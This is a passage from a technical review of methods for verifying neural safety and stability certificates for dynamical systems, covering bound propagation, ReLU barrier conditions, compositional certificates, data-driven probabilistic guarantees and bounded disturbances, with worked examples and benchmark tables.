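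That leaves the product. Suppose the gradient is x, the rate of change is x − 1, and the verifier has to show that their product stays above −0.3 for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The true minimum is −0.25. Ranges alone give a lower bound of −1. A better bound comes from inequalities that Garth McCormick published in 1976. If g and f are never below g₀ and f₀, then (g − g₀)(f − f₀) is never negative, and multiplying out gives

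g·f ≥ f₀·g + g₀·f − g₀·f₀.

The same method works with the upper limits. Here the two inequalities show that the product is at least −x and at least x − 1, so it is also at least their average, −0.5.

This still isn't enough, so the verifier splits the interval. Halves raise the bound to −0.375, and quarters raise it to −0.281, which completes the proof. With ranges alone, repeated halving would take 16 equal pieces. If each of four state variables had to be split the same way, the proof would need 256 pieces, or 65,536 with ranges alone.

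Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions, and split only those where the bounds are inconclusive. The opposite bounds can prove that a condition fails, so the method also supplies counterexamples for a CEGIS loop. It checks control barrier functions, which require only that at each state some permitted input keeps the system safe. These functions are positive on the safe side, the reverse of Fossil 2's convention.

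The test covered six problems with two to four state variables. All the networks used tanh, and dReal checked the same trained networks where it could. Each row is a different problem:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Bound propagation | Regions examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
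| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

Bound propagation certified all six networks and was more than 300 times faster on the two that dReal finished. The largest has over 65,000 weights, compared with about 150 in Fossil 2's tool paper. Larger networks can follow the edge of the safe region more closely, so the certificate covers more starting states.

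But these results mainly extend verification to larger networks, since no system has more than four state variables. Networks of the same size took from 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes to verify. Most of the splitting happened where the barrier or its condition is close to 0, so a certificate with little slack is slow to check whatever its size.

### When sensors measure only part of the state

The number of variables grows quickly when the controller doesn't receive the whole state. Control engineers use the term output feedback for a controller that works from measurements or estimates instead. An observer is software that estimates the variables the sensors don't measure. It runs a copy of the model alongside the machine and corrects the copy when the predicted measurements differ from the real ones.

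*From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026), a review of stability methods, stresses that the certificate must then cover the machine and the observer together. A small example shows why. Let the system be x' = x + u and the controller u = −2x̂, where x̂ is the estimate. Suppose the estimation error e = x − x̂ obeys e' = −3e. The closed loop is

x' = −x + 2e,  e' = −3e.

With perfect estimates, x² is a Lyapunov function. With an estimation error e, its Lie derivative is −2x² + 4xe, which is positive at x = e = 0.1, so x² no longer qualifies. Adding e² fixes this, because the Lie derivative of x² + e² is −2(x − e)² − 4e², which is negative everywhere except at the origin.

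The proof now involves two variables instead of one. An observer that estimates every state variable doubles the number of variables, so a drone model with 12 variables becomes a problem with 24. For linear systems, engineers can design the observer and the controller separately and then combine them, but this is not guaranteed to work for nonlinear systems in general.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use α,β-CROWN for such closed loops in discrete time. The verifier accepts only boxes, whereas a Lyapunov proof concerns a sublevel set, whose shape depends on V. The way round this is to check an "or" at every state x in a box. In the form that Li and colleagues give, one of these must hold:

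- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x lies outside the sublevel set,
- V falls by at least a fixed fraction in the next step, and the next state is still in the box.

The box has to appear in the second condition because a discrete-time system can jump out of it to states the verifier never checked.

Yang and colleagues bound both alternatives and split the box wherever neither bound is conclusive. Near the equilibrium, V hardly changes from one step to the next, so the bounds have to be especially tight there. Yang and colleagues therefore change the splitting rule to favour splits through the equilibrium. They then use bisection to find the largest ρ that passes, repeatedly testing the midpoint between a value that passes and one that fails.

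In continuous time, Li and colleagues leave out a small sublevel set around the equilibrium, where verification would be difficult. The resulting certificate proves that trajectories enter this set and stay there, but not that they converge to the equilibrium.

One can also verify the observer and the controller separately. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) trains an observer with a guaranteed limit on its error, so a controller certificate that tolerates errors of that size remains valid. In the example above, if |e| never exceeds 0.1, x² still falls whenever |x| is above 0.2. Separate proofs avoid doubling the variables, but they show only that the state ends up near 0.

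*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) bounds the activation functions by simple sectors and looks for a quadratic Lyapunov function. This turns the proof into matrix inequalities like those in sum-of-squares programming and avoids splitting the state space. An extension covers recurrent controllers that receive only measurements. However, the quadratic template can be too restrictive, as the first example from the Fossil 2 paper showed.

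### Networks with kinks

ReLU networks are popular and easy to bound, but a ReLU has no slope at 0, where its graph bends. The Lie derivative of a ReLU network is therefore undefined at some states. Some earlier checks assigned a slope at 0 anyway.

A gradient check can wrongly accept a ReLU network as a safety certificate. Let h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, and let the safe states be those with h ≥ 0. Under x' = −1, the state moves left and leaves the safe set. But common training software takes the slope of a ReLU at 0 to be 0, so it computes the gradient of h at x = 0 as 0. The product of that gradient with the dynamics is then also 0, and a check that requires this product to be at least 0 would accept h for any dynamics.

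Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, found an exact condition that needs no slope at the kinks. A ReLU network divides the state space into regions with flat sides, and within each region it is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. Let w be the vector of weights in one region. No trajectory leaves the set where h ≥ 0 if and only if

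w · f(x) ≥ 0 at every state x in the region where h(x) = 0,

for every region that the surface h = 0 crosses or touches along a whole side. In the example, w is 1 on both sides of the kink, so w · f is −1 and the candidate fails.

The condition allows w · f to be exactly 0. Allowing this was a mistake in the 2020 query for smooth barriers, which wrongly accepted x³ because that function is flat at the one point where it equals 0. The same error can't occur here, because a ReLU network has a constant slope throughout a region and Ren and colleagues assume that h isn't 0 on a whole region. Allowing 0 also helps with x' = 0, a safe system in which nothing moves. This system has no barrier of Fossil 2's strict form, but the function 1 − |x| passes the newer condition.

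The algorithm starts with one safe and one unsafe point and bisects the line between them until it finds a region that the surface h = 0 passes through. It then moves across shared sides to neighbouring regions until it has found all the regions the surface passes through, which works if the surface is in one piece. Finally, it checks each region separately. For linear dynamics, each check is a linear program. For polynomial dynamics, Z3 can decide the condition exactly. For dynamics with sines or exponentials, dReal can confirm the condition, but a violation it reports may not be real.

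An earlier exact method, by Zhang and colleagues in 2023, also had to examine the combinations of regions that meet at a point. Ten such regions have 1,023 combinations, whereas the new condition needs at most ten checks. Ren and colleagues compared the two methods on 24 trained networks for four systems with two to six state variables. Their method settled every case, in some by proving the candidate invalid. The earlier method verified five networks, all for the two-state system. For the rest, it gave no answer or ran out of memory.

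The number of regions limits this method. On the six-state system, a network with two layers of 8 neurons took 6 minutes, one with two layers of 10 took 33 minutes, and one with two layers of 12 took 8.6 hours. A three-state system with two layers of 96 neurons took 5.5 hours. Linear bounds need less computation for large networks because they can cover many regions at once.

### Training until the loss proves the claim

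All the methods so far check a finished network. Kranzlmüller and colleagues, whose tests the previous section described, instead compute guaranteed bounds during training and build the loss from them. Kranzlmüller and colleagues represent sets of states by zonotopes, symmetric shapes with flat and possibly slanted sides, and pass whole zonotopes through the network. The loss adds up three kinds of term, where ε is a small positive number:

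- for the unsafe set, max(0, ε − the lower bound of B),
- for the initial set, max(0, the upper bound of B),
- for each piece of a cover of the surface B = 0, max(0, ε + the upper bound of the Lie derivative).

Each bound holds for every point in a set, not just for sampled points, so a loss of 0 proves all three barrier conditions, unless rounding errors make the bounds wrong.

For example, the system x' = −x could have starting states |x| ≤ ½, unsafe states from 2 to 3, and the template B = x − c. At c = 0, B reaches ½ on the starting states, and the Lie derivative −x isn't negative at the zero of B, so two of the three loss terms are positive. Raising c reduces both violations. At c = 1, B is at most −½ on the starting states and at least 1 on the unsafe ones. The interval from 0.9 to 1.1 covers the zero of B, and the Lie derivative is at most −0.9 there, so the loss is 0 and the proof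 is finished.

The cover of the surface B = 0 always includes every zero of B, so it also avoids a problem in Fossil 2's training, where a steep function can leave the thin band without samples. The program builds the cover by repeatedly splitting the state space and discarding pieces where the bounds rule out a zero.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues show that the computation needed for a training step grows only with the square of the layer width and in proportion to the number of pieces. They conclude that the method scales to many dimensions, but they take the number of pieces as given. The number needed for a tight cover can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

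If the pieces are too coarse, the loss can also stay above 0 for a valid certificate. In one test on a two-state system with exponential terms, the same network succeeded in none of ten runs with coarse splitting and in nine with finer splitting. A linear network never succeeded on the two-state system, but it solved a four-state linear problem every time, in about a second. The deepest network solved that linear problem in at most half its runs. The method's perfect score in the main comparison therefore depends on choosing a good network and splitting for each problem, as Fossil 2's results do.

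### Certificates built from parts

A line of 50 cars has about 100 state variables if we count a gap and a speed for each. None of the methods above could verify the line as a single system. But each car reacts only to the car in front, which we can use in a proof.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, certify string stability, which means that a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes down the line. Without it, a light tap on the brakes at the front can become a traffic jam further back. Each car i has its own function Vᵢ, which is 0 at the desired gap and speed. The main condition limits its value after one time step:

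next Vᵢ ≤ (weighted sum of the present V of car i and its neighbours) + (a term for the disturbance),

where the weights for each car add up to less than 1.

Suppose the weights are 0.5 for the car itself and 0.4 for the one in front, and let M be the largest V in the line. Without disturbances, every car's next value is at most 0.5M + 0.4M = 0.9M, so M shrinks by at least 10% per step. If disturbances add at most 1 to each V per step, M ends up at about 10 or lower. Both results hold for any number of cars.

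Training finds the functions and the weights together, and a neural-network verifier such as α,β-CROWN checks each car's condition using only that car and its neighbours. Identical cars in identical positions can share a function, so one check covers them all. Zhou and colleagues compared this reuse with training and checking everything afresh, under a limit of four hours:

| System | Agents | Everything afresh | With reuse |
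|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, some with human drivers | 10 | 1,773 s | 1,108 s |
| Cars, some with human drivers | 50 | timed out | 1,108 s |
| Drones in formation | 6 | timed out | 1,200 s |
| Drones in formation | 20 | timed out | 1,210 s |
| Inverters in a small power grid | 10 | timed out | 920 s |
| Inverters in a small power grid | 50 | timed out | 1,051 s |

The time hardly changes with the number of agents because the set of distinct checks stays about the same. Reuse saves less time when a system grows by adding new parts. Attaching five cars to a verified line of five took 1,653 seconds with reuse and 1,868 without. The difference was small because most of the time went into training.

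In a simulation with a strong, slow disturbance, the original controller let speed errors grow by a factor of up to 4.6 from one car to the next. With the certified controller the factor stayed at 0.993.

Real cars are never identical, so Zhou and colleagues extend the result to agents whose next state depends linearly on some parameters. This requires each V to be convex, meaning that its value at the average of two states is never above the average of its values at those two states. The verifier then only has to check the extreme parameter values. The approach also needs weak coupling, because if each agent reacts strongly to many others, there may be no weights that add up to less than 1. The verifier checks a learned model of each agent, so the proof includes a margin for the model's error. Calculating this margin requires knowing how sharply the true dynamics can vary.

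### Language models that propose certificates

The language models tested in the previous section had special training or left part of the search to a convex program. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tests how well general-purpose chatbots can write barrier certificates as formulas. Its 100 systems have one to eight state variables and run in continuous or discrete time. For 68 of them, the chatbot also has to supply a controller.

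In the simplest test, each model received one prompt per system. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 systems and ChatGPT-4o solved 17. Taheri and colleagues then built a procedure that looks up a similar solved problem as an example, asks the model for a candidate, checks it and returns any violations. It allows up to five rounds with four refinements each. With this procedure, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 systems and ChatGPT-4o solved 46.

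Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 systems on its first attempt without such support, so Taheri and colleagues' conclusion that language models cannot design valid certificates without it is too strong. Their comparison also allows one attempt without support but up to 25 with it. With a retrieved example, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 49 systems on its first attempt, only eight more, and a further 41 by trying again with feedback, as in CEGIS. Both models tested date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

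A candidate must first satisfy the conditions at 5,000 sampled states, which eliminates most bad candidates with little computation. An SMT solver (Z3, Yices or cvc5) then looks for violations everywhere. Where a formula contains functions the solver can't handle, the procedure may replace them with Taylor polynomials. A proof about the polynomial applies to the original only if it accounts for the approximation error, and Taheri and colleagues don't explain how they bound that error.

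Some of the problems are easy. One of the discrete-time systems they present amounts to

x₁(t+1) = −0.01 x₂(t),  x₂(t+1) = 0.01 x₁(t),

so every state moves 99% of the way to the origin in a single step, and a circle between the two sets is a barrier. In a four-state example, the controller can push each state variable directly, which no ordinary machine allows. The ten systems that defeated the full procedure have complicated combinations of trigonometric and exponential terms. For these, finding a candidate was only part of the trouble, since the SMT solvers also timed out on some of the checks.

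### How the methods compare

| Method | Most state variables tested | Dynamics | Certificate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds, Vertovec and colleagues | 4 | smooth, with inputs that enter linearly | tanh networks, up to 512 neurons | sound |
| Exact ReLU condition, Ren and colleagues | 6 | any the solver can handle | ReLU networks, up to 192 neurons | exact for linear and polynomial systems, sound for others |
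| Set-based training, Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 9 | polynomial or not | small networks | sound |
| Certificates from parts, Zhou and colleagues | about 150 | discrete time, similar agents | ReLU networks, 64 neurons per layer | sound if the error margin is right |
| Language model, Taheri and colleagues | 8 | polynomial or not | formulas | sound where the solver checks the exact formula |

The column of state variables is the easiest to misread, because a system with more variables isn't always harder to verify. The 150 variables belong to 50 similar inverters, and the verifier handles at most one inverter and its neighbours at a time. The barrier for the nine-state system depends on only two of its variables. A four-state system with a large neural network and little slack may well be harder to verify than either.

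The running times are also hard to compare. Vertovec and colleagues and Ren and colleagues time only the check of a finished network, while the times for set-based training and for certificates built from parts include the training. One two-state problem, which the Fossil papers call Barr1 and others call Darboux, appears in several of the test suites. Kranzlmüller and colleagues needed 5.2 seconds on average to train and prove a barrier for it, and Fossil needed 5.7. Vertovec and colleagues used a large tanh network for the same system to certify a bigger safe set, so the tasks differed even on this problem.

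## What can be proved when the equations are unknown?

An SMT solver can't check a certificate without the system's equations. Suppose an engineer has no usable model of a delivery drone, only recordings of 1,000 flights. The engineer can train a certificate on those recordings, but they support a weaker claim than Fossil 2's, usually one about probability. To prove a claim about every state, as Fossil 2 does, the engineer has to assume something about the dynamics that the recordings cannot establish.

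### A certificate with a time limit

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, train certificates for discrete-time systems, x(t+1) = f(x(t)), without knowing f. Recorded trajectories are finite, so the certificate conditions cover only a fixed number of steps T, called the horizon. For safety, the function V must be at most 0 on the initial set I and positive on the unsafe set U, as in Fossil 2. Unlike Fossil 2, they also require V to rise by less than (q − p)/T at each of the first T steps of every trajectory from I, where p is the largest value of V on I and q is its smallest value on U.

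V may rise at every step, but it starts at p or lower and gains less than q − p in T steps, so it stays below q and the trajectory cannot be in U during those steps.

For example, a cart starts between 0 and 1 and rolls 0.01 to the right at each step. The unsafe states are those from 3 to 4, and the horizon is 100 steps. With V(x) = x − 1, p is 0 and q is 2, so V may rise by anything less than 0.02 per step. It rises by 0.01, so the certificate is valid. A cart that starts at 1 still reaches the unsafe set after 200 steps, because the certificate covers only the first 100.

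For reachability, V must fall fast enough for the system to reach the goal within T steps. The user picks a level −δ below all the values of V on I. V must be above −δ everywhere in the domain outside the goal, and positive outside the domain. Until V first reaches −δ, it must fall by more than (p + δ)/T per step. For example, if p = −1, δ = 5 and T = 100, V must fall by more than 0.04 per step.

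The certificate for reach-while-avoid also limits how fast V may rise after reaching −δ, to at most (q + δ)/T per step. The trajectory therefore stays safe up to step T even after it has reached the goal. Fossil 2's certificate of the same name does not limit the time taken to reach the goal, but it guarantees nothing after that.

### Training on whole trajectories

The first two safety conditions involve only the network and the sets, not f, so they require no flight data and an SMT solver could check them everywhere. Rickard and colleagues train the network to satisfy them at a dense grid of points. Without an SMT check, the probability bound below depends on the assumption that the conditions also hold between the grid points.

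The third condition needs the recordings. The loss of one trajectory measures how far its worst step exceeds the permitted rise. Training reduces the largest loss among all the trajectories, where Fossil 2 would reduce an average over states. While it does so, the algorithm keeps a list of the trajectories that have influenced the weights. Each round goes as follows:

1. Take the trajectory on the list with the largest loss, and compute the gradient that would reduce this loss.
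2. Look for a trajectory with a loss at least as large whose gradient is at an angle of 90 degrees or more to the first one.
3. If there is one, change the weights according to its gradient and add it to the list. Otherwise, use the gradient from step 1.

The rounds end when the largest loss stops improving. In most rounds, the worst trajectory changes the weights in roughly the same direction as one already on the list, so the list stays short. Every change to the weights comes from a trajectory on the list, and Rickard and colleagues prove that retraining on the list alone, from the same initial weights, produces the same network. They call such a list a compression set. Finding the smallest one would require retraining on every subset of the data, which is infeasible for 1,000 trajectories.

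The algorithm always stops, but it isn't guaranteed to find a good network. If some trajectories still violate the condition, an outer loop removes the whole list from the data and trains again on the rest, repeating this until all the remaining trajectories satisfy the condition. The removed trajectories still count towards the compression set, so removing them to get a better fit weakens the guarantee.

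### From a short list to a probability

Suppose a certificate depends on only 2 of 1,000 trajectories. The other 998 then resemble test data on which the certificate holds. If it failed on more than a fraction ε of all possible trajectories, the chance that it would hold on 998 independent ones is at most (1 − ε)^998.

However, training chose the two trajectories after seeing the data. There are 499,500 ways to choose two out of 1,000, and the size of the list was not fixed in advance either. Adding up the chances of being misled over all possible lists accounts for both. Requiring that total to be at most 0.00001 gives ε = 0.031 for a list of two.

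Rickard and colleagues use a sharper theorem, which Campi and Garatti published in 2023. It sets ε to the solution of

β/(2N) · Σ [C(m,k)/C(N,k)] (1 − ε)^(m−N), summed over m from k to N − 1,

 + β/(6N) · Σ [C(m,k)/C(N,k)] (1 − ε)^(m−N), summed over m from N + 1 to 4N,

 = 1.

Here N is the number of training trajectories and k is the number in the compression set. β is the accepted chance that the data were misleading, and m is only a counter. C(m,k) stands for the number of ways to choose k things out of m. If k = N, the theorem sets ε to 1, which says nothing. For N = 1,000 and β = 0.00001, the equation gives these values:

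| Size of compression set, k | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on failure, ε | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.158 | 0.38 |

The equation does not include the number of state variables or the number of weights. As a result, the bounds do not necessarily scale exponentially with dimension, as the journal version notes (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026). A harder system may still need a longer list.

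The theorem belongs to the scenario approach, a body of results on what a solution found from random samples implies for cases outside the sample. The classical results concern convex problems. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey of the field, give a simple version for a template with v adjustable coefficients:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + v + 1).

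With ten coefficients, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.00001, about 4,500 samples are enough, and we can calculate this number before collecting any. The formula doesn't apply to training a neural network, because that isn't a convex problem. A similar bound can use the size of the compression set instead, but that size is known only after training.

The meaning of a violation rate also depends on what one samples. Many scenario methods draw single states and observe one step from each. A violation rate of 1% then means the condition may fail on 1% of the states, and those states could form a thin ring that every trajectory has to cross. Rickard and colleagues sample whole trajectories, so their ε refers directly to the chance that a trajectory goes wrong.

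### Reading the guarantee exactly

The result is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. With confidence at least 1 − β over the choice of training data, a new trajectory from the same distribution violates the certificate's conditions with probability at most ε. A trajectory that satisfies the conditions has the property, so ε also bounds the probability that a new trajectory lacks it.

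The two probabilities refer to different things. In *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) explain that if one ran the whole procedure many times with fresh data, at most a fraction β of the runs would return a wrong bound. With β = 0.00001, that is at most one run in 100,000. Making β this small takes few extra samples, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. Halving ε takes about twice as many samples.

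ε is the number that matters in use. With ε = 0.01, five failures in 500 flights would be no surprise. The guarantee doesn't identify the dangerous starting states, and they may be the same ones every time. Nor does it cover anything that happens after step T.

The guarantee also requires new flights to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Suppose the recorded flights started at random points on a landing pad, and from next month every flight starts in one corner that makes up 1% of the pad. All the new flights could fail without contradicting ε = 0.01. If we know that the dynamics stay the same and that no set of starting states becomes more than c times as likely as before, the failure probability is at most cε. We can't learn c from the old recordings alone, because it depends on the new conditions.

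The training trajectories must be independent. Twenty consecutive flights on one battery are not independent if the battery's charge affects the motion. Rickard and colleagues also assume that no single trajectory has a positive probability. This excludes a robot that always starts from one of three docking stations, unless its exact starting position varies a little.

### Would it be simpler just to test the system?

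An engineer could skip the certificate and check whether each recorded flight was safe. Suppose all 1,000 were. If the true failure probability were above ε, the chance of 1,000 safe flights in a row would be less than (1 − ε)^1000. Setting this equal to β gives

ε = 1 − β^(1/1000) = 0.0114 for β = 0.00001.

That is lower than any value in the table of compression sets. Rickard and colleagues make the same comparison in their experiments, adapting a theorem on direct testing by Badings and co-workers. The adapted version also allows for failures in the data. They used 1,000 trajectories and β = 0.00001 throughout and averaged over five repetitions. The first three rows concern one linear system with two state variables and a horizon of 100 steps:

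| Task | ε with certificate | Computing time | ε by direct testing | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 0.026 | 4.4 hours | 0.011 | 2.5 s |
| Safety | 0.044 | 2.1 hours | 0.011 | 6 s |
| Reach while avoid | 0.035 | 4.1 hours | 0.011 | 6 s |
| Safety, eight state variables | 0.019 | 0.28 s | 0.011 | 2.3 s |
| Safety, some starts unsafe | 0.387 | 9 hours | 0.038 | 4.4 s |

(One passage of the paper gives 0.01825 for direct testing, but 0.011 is the value that agrees with the formula.)

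The eight-state system is a discrete-time version of the linear system on which Fossil took up to two minutes and failed in some runs. Training on the discrete-time version took a fraction of a second, because the two sets are easy to separate and the outer loop had little or nothing to remove. The two-state system took hours because its trajectories first move towards the unsafe set and then turn away.

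In the last row, Rickard and colleagues enlarged the unsafe set so that about 1.3% of trajectories enter it. Fossil 2 could never certify this system, because the safety claim is false. A probabilistic certificate still exists, but its bound of 0.387 is far above the 1.3% failure rate. The formula gives this bound for a compression set of about 300 trajectories, although only about 13 in 1,000 are unsafe.

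Rickard and colleagues argue that the certificate is useful in itself because it turns a property into a single function of the state, whereas direct testing only shows how often the property holds. They also see the function as a step towards designing controllers from data, which they leave to future work. They note that the difference between the two bounds becomes marginal for large enough N.

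Direct testing is clearly better for someone who only wants to know how often the system fails, because its bound is lower in every row and, for the two-state system, it took seconds instead of hours. The reason to prefer a certificate is that the function could be used later for other purposes, but so far those uses are mostly undemonstrated.

Someone who wants the function itself can still train a certificate by any method on 500 of the trajectories and test its conditions on the other 500. If the conditions hold on all 500 test trajectories, the formula for direct testing applies to the certificate and gives ε = 0.023. That is lower than the compression bound in the first three rows, where passing all 500 tests is plausible because Rickard and colleagues found no violations when they tested their certificates on additional trajectories. For the eight-state system, the compression bound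 is lower, at 0.019, because the compression set was so small that training on all the data worked better than holding half back for testing.

### What happens between two measurements

A sensor records a continuous-time system only at certain moments, and a trajectory could enter the unsafe set between two of them. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, close this gap with a safety margin. They estimate the rate of change of the barrier B from the difference between consecutive measurements. This estimate must stay below the permitted rate, (q − p)/T, by at least

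d = τ · M_f · (M_B L_f + M_f L_B).

Here τ is the longest time between two measurements, M_f is the highest speed at which the state can move, and M_B is the steepest slope of B. The Lipschitz constants L_f and L_B limit how much the dynamics f and the gradient of B, respectively, can change per unit of distance. The state moves by at most τM_f between two measurements, and the bracketed term bounds how much the Lie derivative can change per unit of distance.

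If M_f = 2, the other three constants are 1, and τ = 0.01, then d = 0.06. If B is permitted to rise at a rate of up to 0.02, its measured rate must be below −0.04, so B must be falling when it is measured. Measuring ten times as often reduces d to 0.006, and the measured rate may then be up to 0.014.

The margin makes the guarantee cover the whole trajectory up to time T, with the same ε and β. But the engineer now has to know M_f and L_f, which depend on the unknown equations. M_B and L_B depend on the trained network, so the program has to recompute d during training or use an upper bound that holds for all the networks it might produce.

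### Covering every state

With a Lipschitz constant, one can also drop ε altogether. Write the condition on one step as h(x) ≤ 0, where

h(x) = V(f(x)) − V(x) − c,

and c is the permitted rise per step. Suppose h has the Lipschitz constant L, so that it changes by at most L times the distance between two states. The engineer starts the system at every point of a grid and observes one step from each. If every state lies within a distance r of some grid point, and h is at most −Lr at all the grid points, then h is at most 0 everywhere. The few numbers from the grid have become a proof about a continuum of states.

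In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Safety Controllers via Multiple Control Barrier Certificates*, Nejati and Zamani (2023) obtain safety controllers "with confidence 1" for systems with a finite set of possible inputs. If no single certificate of the chosen form works for the whole state space, their method divides the space into regions and finds a certificate for each. Samari and colleagues describe this as a grid-based method with a deterministic guarantee. Other methods draw the states at random, which leaves a small chance β that the sample doesn't adequately cover the state space.

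The difficulty is the number of grid points. Let L be 2 and c be 0.1. At an equilibrium V doesn't change, so h is −0.1 there, and a grid point at the equilibrium passes only if r is at most 0.05. To cover a cube with sides of length 2 to within this distance, a regular grid needs

- 20 points in one dimension,
- 841 in two,
- about 2.6 million in four,
- about 10¹⁴ in eight.

The permitted rise c also limits the horizon. If V is at most 0 on the initial set and at least 2 on the unsafe set, a rise of 0.1 per step guarantees safety for fewer than 20 steps. A horizon ten times as long requires a tenth of the rise and therefore a grid ten times as fine in every direction, which in four dimensions means 10,000 times as many points.

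Rickard and colleagues compared their method with a random-sampling version of this approach by Nejati, Lavaei and co-workers. For a DC motor with two state variables, the Lipschitz method needed 257,149 samples and about 12 minutes to prove safety with 99% confidence. Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories and less than a second, and obtained ε = 0.01 with the same confidence. For a continuous-time model of a jet engine, they report 6 minutes and ε = 0.015, compared with 85 minutes for the Lipschitz method. Their method is faster but proves a weaker claim, since the Lipschitz method covers every starting state.

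The comparison is more one-sided in four dimensions. Rickard and colleagues calculate that even 10¹⁹ samples would give the Lipschitz method a confidence of only about 10⁻³⁰ on one test system. They obtained ε = 0.020 for a discrete-time version of that system from 1,000 trajectories.

### When the constant is a guess

Someone who doesn't know the equations rarely knows their Lipschitz constant. It can be estimated from the data, and both comparisons by Rickard and colleagues do this for at least some of the systems. Salamati and colleagues suggest fitting a Reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the steepest slopes in the data and using that upper end as the constant.

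Estimating the constant from samples weakens the proof, because the constant is meant to limit how much the dynamics can change between those samples. The steepest slope in the data is never above the true constant and may be far below it. Suppose the dynamics are gentle on the interval from 0 to 1 except for a sharp spike 0.001 wide. A thousand random samples miss the spike with a probability of 37%. The estimated constant is then too low, and the check succeeds even though the certificate may be false at the spike. Fitting a distribution to the slopes helps if they follow it, but that is one more assumption about an unknown system.

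The equations of the four-state test system contain the term √|x₁|, whose slope grows without limit as x₁ approaches 0. If the region under study includes states arbitrarily close to x₁ = 0, the system has no Lipschitz constant there, but an estimate from data will still return a number. The continuous-time guarantee would then be unjustified, because the margin d depends on L_f. The discrete-time guarantee would not be affected, because it doesn't use a Lipschitz constant.

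### Using what one does know

Most engineers know something about their system, even without its equations. Samari and colleagues describe methods that use this knowledge to reduce the data needed by a large amount. For instance, suppose a system with one state variable is linear, x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t), with a and b unknown. It starts at 1, moves to 0.5 with input 0, and then moves to 1.25 with input 1. The first step gives a = 0.5, and the second gives b = 1. These two steps determine the system's behaviour from every state and for every input, so an ordinary certificate can prove a claim without any ε.

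With n state variables and m inputs, the recording needs at least n + m steps, and the states and inputs must vary enough that no step is redundant. In the example, b cannot be determined from a recording in which the input is always 0. The methods in the survey insert the measurements directly into the certificate conditions instead of first solving for the unknown coefficients. Samari and colleagues show that, when the data are noise-free, the measurements describe exactly the same closed loop as the coefficients would.

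The idea extends to polynomial systems if the user can list all the terms that may occur. Extra terms do no harm, but a missing one invalidates the proof. TRUST, a tool by Gardner and co-workers (2025), uses sum-of-squares programming to construct controllers and barrier certificates for linear and polynomial systems from a single recorded trajectory. If the measurements contain noise with a known limit, more than one system could have produced them, so the certificate has to be valid for all of those systems.

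Another useful kind of knowledge is monotonicity: a trajectory that starts higher stays higher, as in some models of traffic and chemical reactions. If state 1 moves to 0.6 and state 2 moves to 1.1, then every state between 1 and 2 moves to a state between 0.6 and 1.1, so two measurements cover the whole interval without a Lipschitz constant. Alavi and co-workers (2025) used monotonicity in neural barrier certificates, and according to the survey their method needs significantly less data than the Lipschitz methods.

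Samari and colleagues recommend choosing among these methods by what one knows and what one can tolerate. The scenario approach requires the least knowledge but leaves a risk of failure. Lipschitz methods remove that risk when the system has few state variables and the Lipschitz constant is trustworthy. Both need many separate runs, and the grid also requires a way to place the system in any chosen state, so Samari and colleagues consider them mainly suited to simulators. A simulated drone can be restarted a million times from any position and speed, but the resulting guarantee applies to the simulation rather than to a real drone.

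Almost all of these methods also assume that sensors measure the whole state. Samari and colleagues list finding certificates from partial measurements as an open problem, along with finding more general certificates for nonlinear systems from a single trajectory.

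## What can be proved when the environment disturbs the system or acts at random?

If the gusts hitting a drone are known never to exceed some strength, a certificate can cover every possible sequence of them. If the gusts have no upper limit but follow a known probability distribution, a certificate can still prove an upper bound on the chance of failure.

### Every disturbance within a limit

Take the system x' = −x again and add a disturbance d:

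x' = −x + d,  |d| ≤ δ.

The disturbance may change at any moment and in any way, as long as it stays within the limit δ. As before, the starting states are |x| ≤ ½, the unsafe states are 2 ≤ |x| ≤ 3, and the barrier is B = x² − 1. Its Lie derivative now depends on d as well:

2x(−x + d) = −2x² + 2xd.

At x = 1 and x = −1, where B equals 0, the worst disturbance pushes outwards at full strength and makes B's rate of change −2 + 2δ, which is negative exactly when δ is below 1. For any such δ, the old proof works unchanged, because B is falling wherever it equals 0, whatever the value of d.

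The system itself stays safe under larger disturbances than this barrier can handle. A constant push of size δ drives the state towards δ but not past it, so the system stays safe until δ exceeds 2. The barrier x² − 3.61, which is 0 at x = ±1.9, proves safety for any δ below 1.9. Without disturbances, the two barriers prove the same thing, so a tool that ignores disturbances has no basis for choosing the better one.

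The solver now looks for a state and a disturbance that together violate the condition, which adds only the variable d to the formula. One can often eliminate d by hand. If each component of d has absolute value at most δ, the worst disturbance adds δ times the sum of the absolute values of B's partial derivatives, and the solver can check the condition with that amount included.

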